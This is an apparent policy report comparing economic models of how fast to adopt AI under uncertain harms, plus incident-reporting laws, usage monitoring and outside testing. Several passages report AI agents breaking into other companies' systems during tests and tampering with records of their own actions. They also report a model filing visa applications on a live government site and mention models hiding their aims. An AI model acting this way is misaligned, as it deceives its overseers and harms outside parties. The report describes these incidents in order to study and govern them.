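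The planner starts with a belief *μ*, the probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Each quiet year makes the planner more optimistic, and the belief changes according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

The odds of a disaster, *μ*/(1 − *μ*), therefore shrink by a factor of e^(−*λt*) over *t* years. If *μ* starts at 10 per cent and *λ* is 0.1, ten quiet years reduce the belief to about 4 per cent. The number of sectors using the technology does not appear in the equation, so the planner learns just as fast if nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption partly for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

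In each sector, the planner compares this year's gain from the new technology with the expected loss if a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck. The planner adopts it where the damage, as a multiple of the technology's power, is below a threshold *L*:

*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g_N*) × [(*α* − *R*)/(*μλη*) − *R*/(*ρ* − *g_O*)].

Here *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector, *R* is the ratio of the old technology's quality to the new one's, and *η* is the chance that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it after a disaster. The planner discounts the future at rate *ρ*. The new technology improves at rate *g_N* and the old one at rate *g_O*. The formula assumes that damage is at least as large as the output the new technology produces.

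Suppose *α* is 1 and *R* is 2/3, so the new technology produces 50 per cent more than the old one. Let *μ* and *λ* both be 0.1, *η* 0.5, *ρ* 0.05 and *g_O* 0.01, and let damage range evenly across sectors from one to four times output. The yearly chance that a given adopter suffers a disaster and is stuck is then *μλη*, or 0.005. The expression in square brackets is 66.7 − 16.7 = 50. If the new technology improves by 2 per cent a year, *L* is 1 + 0.03 × 50 = 2.5, and half of the sectors should adopt it. If it improves by 4 per cent a year, *L* falls to 1.5, and only about 17 per cent should.

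A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, as an example with a single sector shows. The new technology produces one unit a year, adopting it gains a third of a unit, and the damage would be twice output. A sector stuck with the technology would then lose a net one unit in the first year, and the loss would grow as the technology became more powerful. In present value, a permanent loss that grows by 2 per cent a year equals about 33 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 4 per cent equals 100 times. After adding the old technology's lost output and multiplying by the 0.005 chance, the expected loss is 0.25 units in the slower case and 0.58 in the faster one. The gain of 0.33 units exceeds the expected loss only in the slower case. Faster growth also shifts more of the benefits into the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of the total.

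That comparison holds beliefs and current quality fixed. Over time, faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which favours adoption. The formula for the threshold over time that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give in their *Online Appendix* still implies later adoption with faster growth: every sector in the example adopts after about 5 years with 2 per cent growth and after about 11½ years with 4 per cent. In their own illustration, the two technologies start equal, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent and the average wait for one is 20 years. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

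The result depends on the damage being large and on sectors being stuck with the technology for ever. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption when the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, because even a stuck sector would still gain. If stuck sectors in the example could stop using the technology after ten years, the total loss would be worth about 8.6 times the first year's loss at 2 per cent growth and 9.5 times at 4 per cent. Growth would then make little difference, and every sector should adopt immediately in both cases. So the argument for slow adoption is strong for permanent harms but much weaker for harms that take ten years to repair.

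Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all users would delay adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring adoption in the most dangerous sectors until the planner is more confident that the technology is safe.

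### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning about harm can happen without general use, which the economist Joshua Gans calls "lab learning". In Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, he instead assumes learning by doing, where harm shows up only in real use. He argues that in this case society learns nothing by waiting, and learning generally favours faster adoption.

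In the first period of Gans's two-period model, the planner chooses a share *x* of full adoption. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. Adoption reveals any harm with probability *x*, so full adoption always reveals it and adoption by a tenth of the economy reveals it one time in ten. If no harm appears, the planner's belief that the technology is harmful falls from *μ* to *μ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *μx*). The planner then chooses how much to adopt in the second period, whose results are discounted slightly by a factor *δ*.

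Suppose a technology has a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a 40 per cent chance of harm, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected result of full adoption in one period is 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt. If adoption is reversible, however, the planner can stop if harm appears. The planner then accepts an expected loss of 0.2 for a 60 per cent chance of learning that the technology is safe and keeping it, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Full adoption is therefore worth +0.34.

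A cautious trial would do worse. If adoption covers less than a quarter of the economy, finding no harm is too weak a result to change the planner's mind, so the trial brings a loss and no benefit. Between 25 and 35 per cent, the result can change the planner's mind, but the trial still makes a loss on average. These results follow from Gans's assumption that information increases in direct proportion to use.

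If adoption is irreversible, those who adopt in the first period must continue even after the harm is known. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, full adoption is then worth −0.38 and every level of partial adoption also has a negative value, so the planner should not adopt at all. At 30 per cent, the planner should start with about 59 per cent of the economy, which gives a good chance of discovering any harm and keeps the rest out of danger until the planner knows more.

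The table gives the share of the economy that should adopt in the first period. "No learning" means the planner expects no new information before the second period.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

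When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists adopt less and pessimists adopt more. An optimistic planner, at 30 per cent, would have adopted everywhere without that chance but now holds some of the economy back. A pessimistic planner, at 35 per cent, would not have adopted at all but now finds a large, permanent experiment worthwhile. A rule that uncertainty always calls for delay, or always for speed, would therefore be wrong for one of them.

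With reversible adoption, full use is best as long as the chance of harm is no higher than (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), which is about 49 per cent here. Gans (2024), a January 2024 draft of the paper, has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to about 90 per cent, but the draft's own expression for the expected value leads to *d* + *δb*. With irreversible adoption and a 30 per cent chance of harm, the draft's formula gives a starting share of 77 per cent, whereas maximising its expected value gives 59 per cent. As the chance of harm rises from about 21 per cent to about 37.5 per cent, the corrected share falls steadily from 100 per cent to 41 per cent, and then drops to zero. These corrections narrow the case for early adoption but do not change its logic.

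In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans expects some of AI's consequences to be hard to reverse, and he does not conclude that society should simply rush ahead. He prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause in development. That advice is sensible, but it fits only loosely with his model, where society learns very little from small experiments.

Reversing adoption also requires a workable alternative. Gans points out that by the time people discover the harm in one kind of AI, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor and later made it hard to change course. He therefore favours funding several designs, including ones that few people use yet. Such funding could make adoption more reversible before anyone knows what will go wrong.

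Preparing for harm can partly replace learning from it. Better cyber defences or support for people who lose their jobs, for instance, might reduce the damage in the example from 3 to 2. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, that would reduce the value of being able to learn from reversible use from 0.54 to 0.27. People would have less reason to adopt AI early to find out how dangerous it is, but more reason to use it for its direct benefits.

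### What a pause would have to teach

The dispute between the two models bears directly on pauses. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper by the journal Economic Policy, says that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it. If nobody can learn anything in that time, the planner faces the same choice afterwards and has lost the benefits in between. In both models, such a pause makes sense only if the planner was already so worried that it would be better not to adopt at all.

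Gans's example can be used to calculate how much a planner would have to learn during a pause to justify it. Suppose that instead of adopting, the planner spends the first period on lab work that would detect a real harm with probability *p*. If the chance of harm is 40 per cent, the pause has no value when *p* is below 25 per cent, because a clean result from such weak tests would not justify going ahead. Above that level, its value is 0.72*p* − 0.18. If the tests always found the harm, the pause would be worth 0.54, compared with 0.34 for full reversible adoption, because the planner would learn as much without anyone being harmed. The pause is better than full reversible adoption if *p* is above about 72 per cent.

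Real use may also fail to reveal harm. If full adoption detects harm with probability *s*, its value in the reversible case is 0.72*s* − 0.38, which is positive only if *s* is above about 53 per cent. Lab work can be up to 28 percentage points less likely to find the harm and still be as good a choice, as long as its own chance of finding it is above 25 per cent. The lab has this advantage because use exposes people to the harm that the planner is trying to find. The advantage disappears if harm is unlikely enough that the benefits of using the technology while learning about it make up for the expected harm.

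The evidence from AI suggests that *p* and *s* both vary with the kind of harm. Developers learned while testing agents that the agents could break into other companies' systems, and they might have learned this sooner with a longer period of closed testing and better monitoring. The trial of novices in biology was also lab learning, and a six-month pause would have been too short for it.

Some effects are very hard to study in a lab. Gans gives the example of education, where generative AI may discourage students at first by making it harder to assess their work, but later give them new ways to learn. A short experiment would detect the first effect and miss the second. It could also make a social media algorithm look harmless because people had not yet changed their behaviour in response. He thinks lab learning works best where a product behaves much the same in tests as in ordinary use,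 as with medicines and building materials.

But a harm that appears only in use may still be hard to identify. Despite mass use of AI, it is still unclear whether it is taking jobs from young workers, and a small user trial failed to reveal GPT-4o's flattery. In Gans's model, adopting everywhere resolves the uncertainty within one period, which is an optimistic assumption about learning by doing. If use spreads before anyone is set up to measure its effects, *s* may be quite low, in which case the planner takes the risk but learns little.

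Gans also considers a single planner, whereas in practice each country makes its own policy. A country that waits can learn from one that goes ahead, so each country has a reason to wait, but if they all wait, there is less to learn from. Full adoption in one place could therefore be worth more to the world than to the people who live there and bear the harm.

### Trial first, then release or withdrawal

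Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint whose first version dates from 2023, study how large a trial should be before general release and who should decide what happens next. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or to *m* people first. The trial produces useful information with probability (*m*/*k*)^*a*, where *k* is the number of people needed to make this certain and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1/2, a trial on *k*/100 people has a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information. If information were proportional to use, as in Gans's model, the chance would be 1 per cent.

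When the expected harm is too large for immediate release, a trial of some size is always worthwhile because the first few participants provide so much information. This result assumes that trials have no fixed costs. If they did, the developer or planner would neither test nor release some algorithms.

The best trial size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the expected loss from exposing one more person now. If *a* is 1/2, doubling this ratio makes the best trial four times as large, up to the limit *k*. Developers see a higher ratio than the planner because they ignore most of the harm to other people and are at least as optimistic as the planner about its size. So they run trials that are too large and afterwards release some algorithms that the planner would withdraw. A developer that bears none of the harm, and whose product people are willing to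 pay for, would skip the trial.

The trial also leaves some uncertainty about how far an algorithm departs from what is good for its users or for society. Harm in the model grows with the square of that departure, so large departures matter much more than small ones. The planner may therefore withdraw an algorithm even if the trial's estimate of its departure is small, because the estimate may still be very uncertain.

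Economists often recommend taxing a firm for the harm it does to others, so that it takes the harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this may fail when people disagree about the risk. Suppose releasing a product would earn its developer $10 million but might cause $200 million of harm to others. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 10 per cent, and the developer thinks it is 2 per cent. If the law makes the developer pay for any harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay $4 million and releases the product, even though the regulator expects $20 million of harm. A penalty equal to the harm may therefore not deter a developer who thinks the harm is less likely than the regulator does.

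The regulator could instead charge the $20 million in advance, which would stop this release. But a charge based on the regulator's own estimate would still lead to a trial of the wrong size, because an optimistic developer is too confident of good results and so overvalues the trial. To correct this, the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs and charge optimists more. Developers would then claim to be more worried than they are. A single rate per user for all developers can be right only on average.

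Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of people in the trial, look at the results, and then approve or forbid wider release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants to include at least as many people as the limit allows. They therefore all run a trial of the right size. A very steep tax that took all the revenue from any other choice would have the same effect, so the result is an argument only against taxes at a constant rate.

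The weak point in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is that it measures social welfare using the regulator's beliefs, which assumes that the regulator is right and an optimistic developer is wrong. If a developer was optimistic because it understood its product better, the limit would delay something useful. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making firms pay for damage works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risk. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability after the event does better than restrictions in advance in many situations. In practice, the choice between the two therefore depends on whether AI companies are better informed than regulators or just more optimistic, and they could easily be both.

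Liability also has a problem that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. A company has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that limits on liability weaken taxes on realised harm but leave their policy of trial and approval effective.

They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would hold back a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. One company's decision shows that voluntary trials happen, but not whether developers make them the right size or would withdraw a profitable model after a bad result.

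### Why the answers differ

The table sets out the main assumptions and the advice that follows from them.

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of learning | The passage of time | Use, in proportion to its extent | A trial, in which the first users teach the most |
| Reversibility | Each adopting sector may be stuck | Either everyone can go back or nobody can | Everyone can go back, apart from a special case |
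| Technology | Improves steadily, and damage grows with it | Same in both periods | Same in both periods |
| Advice when large harm is possible | Adopt slowly, starting where damage would be smallest | If reversible, adopt fully unless harm is too likely; if not, adopt partly or not at all | Run a limited trial, then release or withdraw |

Changing one assumption is often enough to change the advice. In Gans's irreversible example with a 40 per cent chance of harm, the planner should not adopt at all. If the chance of discovering harm rose with the square root of adoption, as Guerreiro and colleagues' formula allows, starting with about 24 per cent of the economy would be worth +0.04. The benefit, damage and irreversibility are unchanged, but adoption in a quarter of the economy now gives a 50 per cent chance of finding the harm instead of 25 per cent.

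"Irreversible" also means different things in the two models. In Gans's model, the first adopters are stuck but the planner can still protect everyone else, so an experiment may be worthwhile even if its effects on them are permanent. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversibility as a case in which nothing that happens later counts. A trial then has no value, and the regulator should allow only algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. Gans's version fits a town whose schools come to depend on a chatbot while other towns wait to see the results. Guerreiro and colleagues' version is closer to publishing a model's weights, because once anyone can copy them, there is no larger release left to prevent.

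Reversible adoption is a reasonable starting assumption for an AI product that a company runs on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But withdrawing a product does not undo its effects, such as what someone has already done on its advice. Going back also becomes more expensive as people build their work around a product, as Collingridge argued about cars. A planner who assumes that adoption will remain reversible because it is reversible today may therefore adopt too much.

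### If capability rises while adoption waits

Safety advocates worry about a case where society delays using AI but developers keep improving it. Acemoglu and Lensman model part of this case, with a new technology that improves at the same rate whether or not anyone has adopted it, and whose potential damage grows as it improves. If it improves by 4 per cent a year, a sector that waits ten years adopts a technology with about one and a half times the power and potential damage.

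But in their model the probability of disaster doesn't rise with capability, so ten years without a disaster are equally reassuring however much the technology has changed. A planner can therefore learn from weak systems that strong ones are safe. Many people doubt that this is possible with AI.

A small change to the belief equation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year there is a probability *ν* that growing capability will turn a technology that was safe into a dangerous one. The equation becomes

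d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*) + *ν*(1 − *μ*),

and the belief settles where *μ* equals *ν*/*λ*. In the earlier example, *λ* was 0.1 and the planner began with a 10 per cent belief in disaster. If *ν* is only 1 per cent a year, the belief stays at 10 per cent for ever, because new dangers appear as fast as quiet years rule out old ones.

Adoption still grows because the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, but with 2 per cent growth, full adoption should take about 40 years instead of 5. With 4 per cent growth, adoption should never cover more than two thirds of the sectors, and the sectors with the highest potential damage should never adopt the technology. Waiting then no longer makes adoption safe everywhere, so the planner would need faster learning, a way to make damage reversible, or fewer new dangers.

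In Gans's model, the technology is the same in both periods, so a lesson from the first always applies to the second. To relax this in the reversible example, suppose that with probability *c* the second system is harmful exactly when the first one was. Otherwise, the second system also has a 40 per cent chance of harm, independent of the first. Full early adoption is then worthwhile only if *c* is above about 48 per cent, because below that the lesson is too unlikely to apply to the second system.

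Growth in capability can strengthen or weaken the case for learning by doing. If the second system has double the benefits and double the damage, the required value of *c* drops to about 32 per cent, because a valid lesson is worth more when more is at stake. If only the damage doubles, *c* must be above about 74 per cent. Rapid progress may also reduce *c* if stronger systems fail in new ways. OpenAI's argument for learning from use is therefore quite strong if benefits and damage grow in proportion and lessons usually transfer, but weak if damage grows faster than benefits and the failures are unfamiliar.

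Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the algorithm does not change between the trial and the release decision. If a trial takes a year and the developer has a better model after four months, the regulator will be deciding on a model that is already out of date. The developer could start a new trial for each model, but unless the trials are short, the approved model will always lag behind the best one. This lag is harmless if people use only approved models, but it may not be if the developer uses its newest model internally or a competitor releases one elsewhere without a trial.

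The rapid growth in AI capability also fits poorly with Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The model requires the technology's growth rate to be lower than the planner's discount rate, since otherwise the total value of the technology's output is infinite. When damage is large, the best level of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate. A time horizon that doubles every few months grows much faster than any normal discount rate, but it measures the length of tasks, whereas the model's growth rate refers to economic output. The doubling time therefore can't be put into the formula to show that nobody should use AI.

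None of the models lets adoption affect the rate of AI progress. But sales help pay for research, so slower adoption might delay the development of stronger systems as well as people's exposure to them. That would give society more time with each generation of AI, a benefit of slower adoption that the models omit. This benefit might be small if investors keep funding research because they expect later sales, or if AI does much of the research itself.

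All three models also make harm proportional to adoption, so a planner who sets adoption to zero avoids all harm, however capable the technology becomes. This is a fair approximation for job losses and harm to schools, but not for accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

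## Getting evidence from deployment sooner

The economic models take the speed of learning as given, but people can change it. In the incidents of 2026, much of the delay came from developers not searching their records or not passing on what they found. Fixing these problems doesn't require a scientific advance. Some other delays, such as the time an experiment on people takes, are much harder to shorten.

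### How aviation learns from near misses

US aviation learns from many incidents that hurt nobody, through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. The system grew out of a failure to share a warning widely enough. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared the news only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had good reason to keep quiet, because the FAA can penalise them and suspend their certificates. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. NASA took over in 1976 and received about 400 reports a month from the start, and 106,087 in the whole of 2023.

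Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report voluntarily. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the person who sent it. The staff then remove everything that could identify that person, destroy the original and add selected reports to a public database. If a report describes a hazard, they alert whoever can correct it. In 2023, for example, they pointed out that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

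In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. People also report for other reasons, since about 42 per cent of reports don't involve an infraction, according to AOPA.

The system has produced 7,436 alerts from nearly 2.1 million reports, or one for every 278. Most reports therefore lead to no urgent action, which suggests that a scheme can tolerate many false alarms if experienced people sort the reports. The reports can't be used to estimate how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. NASA also has no power to fix the hazards itself.

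AI companies would find it harder to copy the confidentiality of pilots' reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the details of an incident may reveal which company was involved and how it trains its models. Employees could still report incidents to a body that has no power to punish them, and that body could share what kind of failure occurred without the technical details.

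### What developers must report

California's law puts the duty on companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

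- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

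At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That makes sense for the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. The test was designed to measure hacking, and the agents had tampered with records of their own actions, which looks like deception. But METR and Redwood did not publish that finding until 26 August, and the law doesn't say how much the risk must rise. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

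Nobody outside the state government can easily tell whether any company has filed a report. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't give the number filed. The legislator who chaired the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The first annual summary, with names removed, is due from January 2027, so an incident in early 2027 might not appear in a summary until 2028.

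Other schemes differ in their deadlines and in whom they cover.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Individuals to NASA, voluntarily | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers to a state office called DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
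| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or knows facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That category is closer to the incidents of 2026 than most of California's are, but it is less clear how far the EU duty applies to models still in testing. The EU has postponed some of its rules, including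 the high-risk rules, to 2027 and 2028. The AI Act doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

The US government has gone further in its stated demands. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The demand included no penalty and no stated means of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

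The Medicare case shows how much a notification deadline can help. OpenAI had a record of the intrusion at least 29 days before it wrote to the Australian agency. A duty to tell the victim within 15 days would have brought that message forward by at least two weeks, and a 72-hour duty by at least 26 days. Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI find the intrusion sooner.

In the Hugging Face case, the early warnings mattered more than the final report. If near misses had been reportable, New York's deadline would have required a report on the 27 June alert by 30 June, eight days before the main attack began. California's deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Even an early report might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff saw the alert and let the test continue, and an official with a short summary would have known less than they did. Reports would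 be more useful if the same office also heard from victims, because it could then compare a developer's report of stray agents with another company's report of an unexplained intruder. Both states let members of the public report incidents, which makes this possible.

### Under-reporting and rare harms

SB 53 relies mainly on companies to report themselves. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for a large AI developer. The law's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer on another team who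 notices something odd in the records, must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the new protection.

Under-reporting is most dangerous when harmless incidents are the main warning of a serious one. Suppose each incident has a chance *q* of being a disaster instead of a near miss, people report a share *r* of near misses, and analysts need *k* reports to recognise the pattern. About *k*/*r* incidents will happen before anyone recognises it, and the chance that at least one is a disaster is roughly 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*k*/*r*). If *q* is one in 1,000 and *k* is 5, that chance is about 1 per cent when people report half of the near misses and about 5 per cent when they report a tenth. This is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold than California's, since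 most of the state's categories require harm to have already happened.

A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and lists how to sort reports by importance among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. One approach is to start with a rough definition of a near miss and revise it after seeing which reports come in. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that imperfect practices may be the fastest way to gather the data needed for better ones. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, was writing mainly about companies' own policies, and conceded that governments find it much harder to keep revising their rules.

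Faster reporting does very little about harms that have no near misses to report. The first person to misuse a model for a biological attack may leave no visible failures beforehand, and a model that hides its aims until it can act on them would deliberately leave none.

Reporting duties for frontier developers also don't cover what other people do with smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would be monitoring those machines. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept cases about any system, however small the harm, and anyone can read them. But they draw largely on news reports, so they usually add an incident only after a journalist has found it.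 Such a database could not have listed Google's break-ins of May 2026 until they became public in September.

### Looking for patterns in use

Developers can also look for changes across all their users' conversations without waiting for someone to report an incident. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. A Claude model writes a short description of each conversation that leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. The tool drops groups that come from too few people and checks the rest for private information. An analyst may learn, for example, that many people are asking for help with tax forms, without reading what any of them wrote.

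Anthropic's Economic Index uses this method to match conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Its first report, in February 2025, found that people worked with Claude on a task in 57 per cent of use and handed the task over in 43 per cent. The second report appeared in late March and included data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about a month earlier. By contrast, the first payroll study of young workers' jobs came 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But the index doesn't measure employment, so it can show that people are asking Claude to translate documents, but not whether a translator has lost work as a result.

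Outsiders can't properly check such results without the conversations, which Anthropic keeps private for good reasons, and without knowing what the grouping left out. Anthropic publishes summary data, but its own model writes the descriptions and its staff decide what to measure. A company may also be reluctant to publish a pattern that makes its product look dangerous. An outside evaluator could test part of the method by adding made-up conversations with known contents and checking whether the summaries describe them correctly. That would show whether the tool works, but not whether the company publishes everything important it finds.

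The privacy rules also make rare harms harder to see, because a group too small to publish may be the first sign of a new problem. Developers can search for such cases internally with automated detectors, but false alarms are then a serious problem. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1,010 conversations per million, of which fewer than 10 are dangerous. Staff who find nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 alerts may stop reading them carefully. It would help to run a second, slower check on the flagged conversations and to look at several conversations by the same user together.

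### Testers from outside

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Government specialists can help it look for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, and its staff try to get past the models' safeguards. In late 2024, the institute and its US counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings about four weeks after the Claude model came out and about two weeks after o1 did. The developers could use the results before publication, but other companies and the public could not.

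METR has worked more slowly when examining a company's own claims. Its review of Anthropic's mid-July models took until November, and its study of the company's acceleration took eleven weeks. This work takes time because the evaluators must learn how a company operates before they know what to ask for. If they keep working with the company, they can avoid repeating much of that learning.

The commitments of September 2026 were based on the idea of permanent access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see models during training and internal use, when the public has no evidence about those models. Someone who knew both what OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May and what the monitoring tool had flagged in June might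 have connected the two.

But access is useful only if researchers can investigate the right questions. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine 18 days of the Hugging Face episode, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and response had worked. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour quite well but say little about why the company took so long to react. Companies do have legitimate secrets, but evaluators can agree not to publish training methods or security weaknesses, which restricts them much less than agreeing not to investigate the company's conduct.

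### Trials ready to run again

A standing trial could remove much of the delay from experiments on people. The novice biology trial was published eight months after it began, and more than half of that time came after the last session. Preparation adds further delay, because researchers must design the tasks, find a laboratory, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. If preparation took four months, the whole process would take a year. A team that kept the laboratory, tasks, approval and analysis ready might recruit in one month, run the sessions in three and publish a first result a month later, for a total of five months. If the time horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in those five months, compared with eightfold in a year.

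The sessions would still take three months, because novices need time to learn laboratory work. Starting a new group every month would produce monthly results, but each result would still take five months. A quick first result would have less outside review, so governments should treat it as provisional.

Repeating the biology trial could also give a more precise estimate of how much AI helps. The original estimate was imprecise partly because the trial was small. Pooling four trials of that size would roughly halve the width of the 95 per cent interval, from 0.74–2.62 to about 1.0–1.9. However, pooling assumes that AI helps equally in each trial, and the reason for repeating the trial is that newer models may help more. Researchers could more safely combine the groups that worked without AI, if the tasks stayed the same and internet searches did not start returning AI answers. Each trial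 would also need new participants, because someone who has finished one is no longer a novice.

Researchers can study slow harms with a standing panel of people who answer the same questions every few months. If some of them later lose their jobs or become lonely, researchers will already have a record of how much they used AI and for what. A panel that also recorded who works from home would have helped economists judge whether AI or remote work was reducing young people's employment. The panel has to start early and keep its questions the same, whereas the US Census Bureau changed the questions in its survey of AI use by firms. A panel can shorten the debate about what caused a harm, but it can't detect the harm before it develops.

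### AI systems as safety researchers

Once researchers can measure a failure, AI may help them find a fix much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct in small open models. The failures included flattery, deception, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result for the others to build on.

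The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test for each fault from the agents. The leading method improved the hidden test result for all ten faults, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

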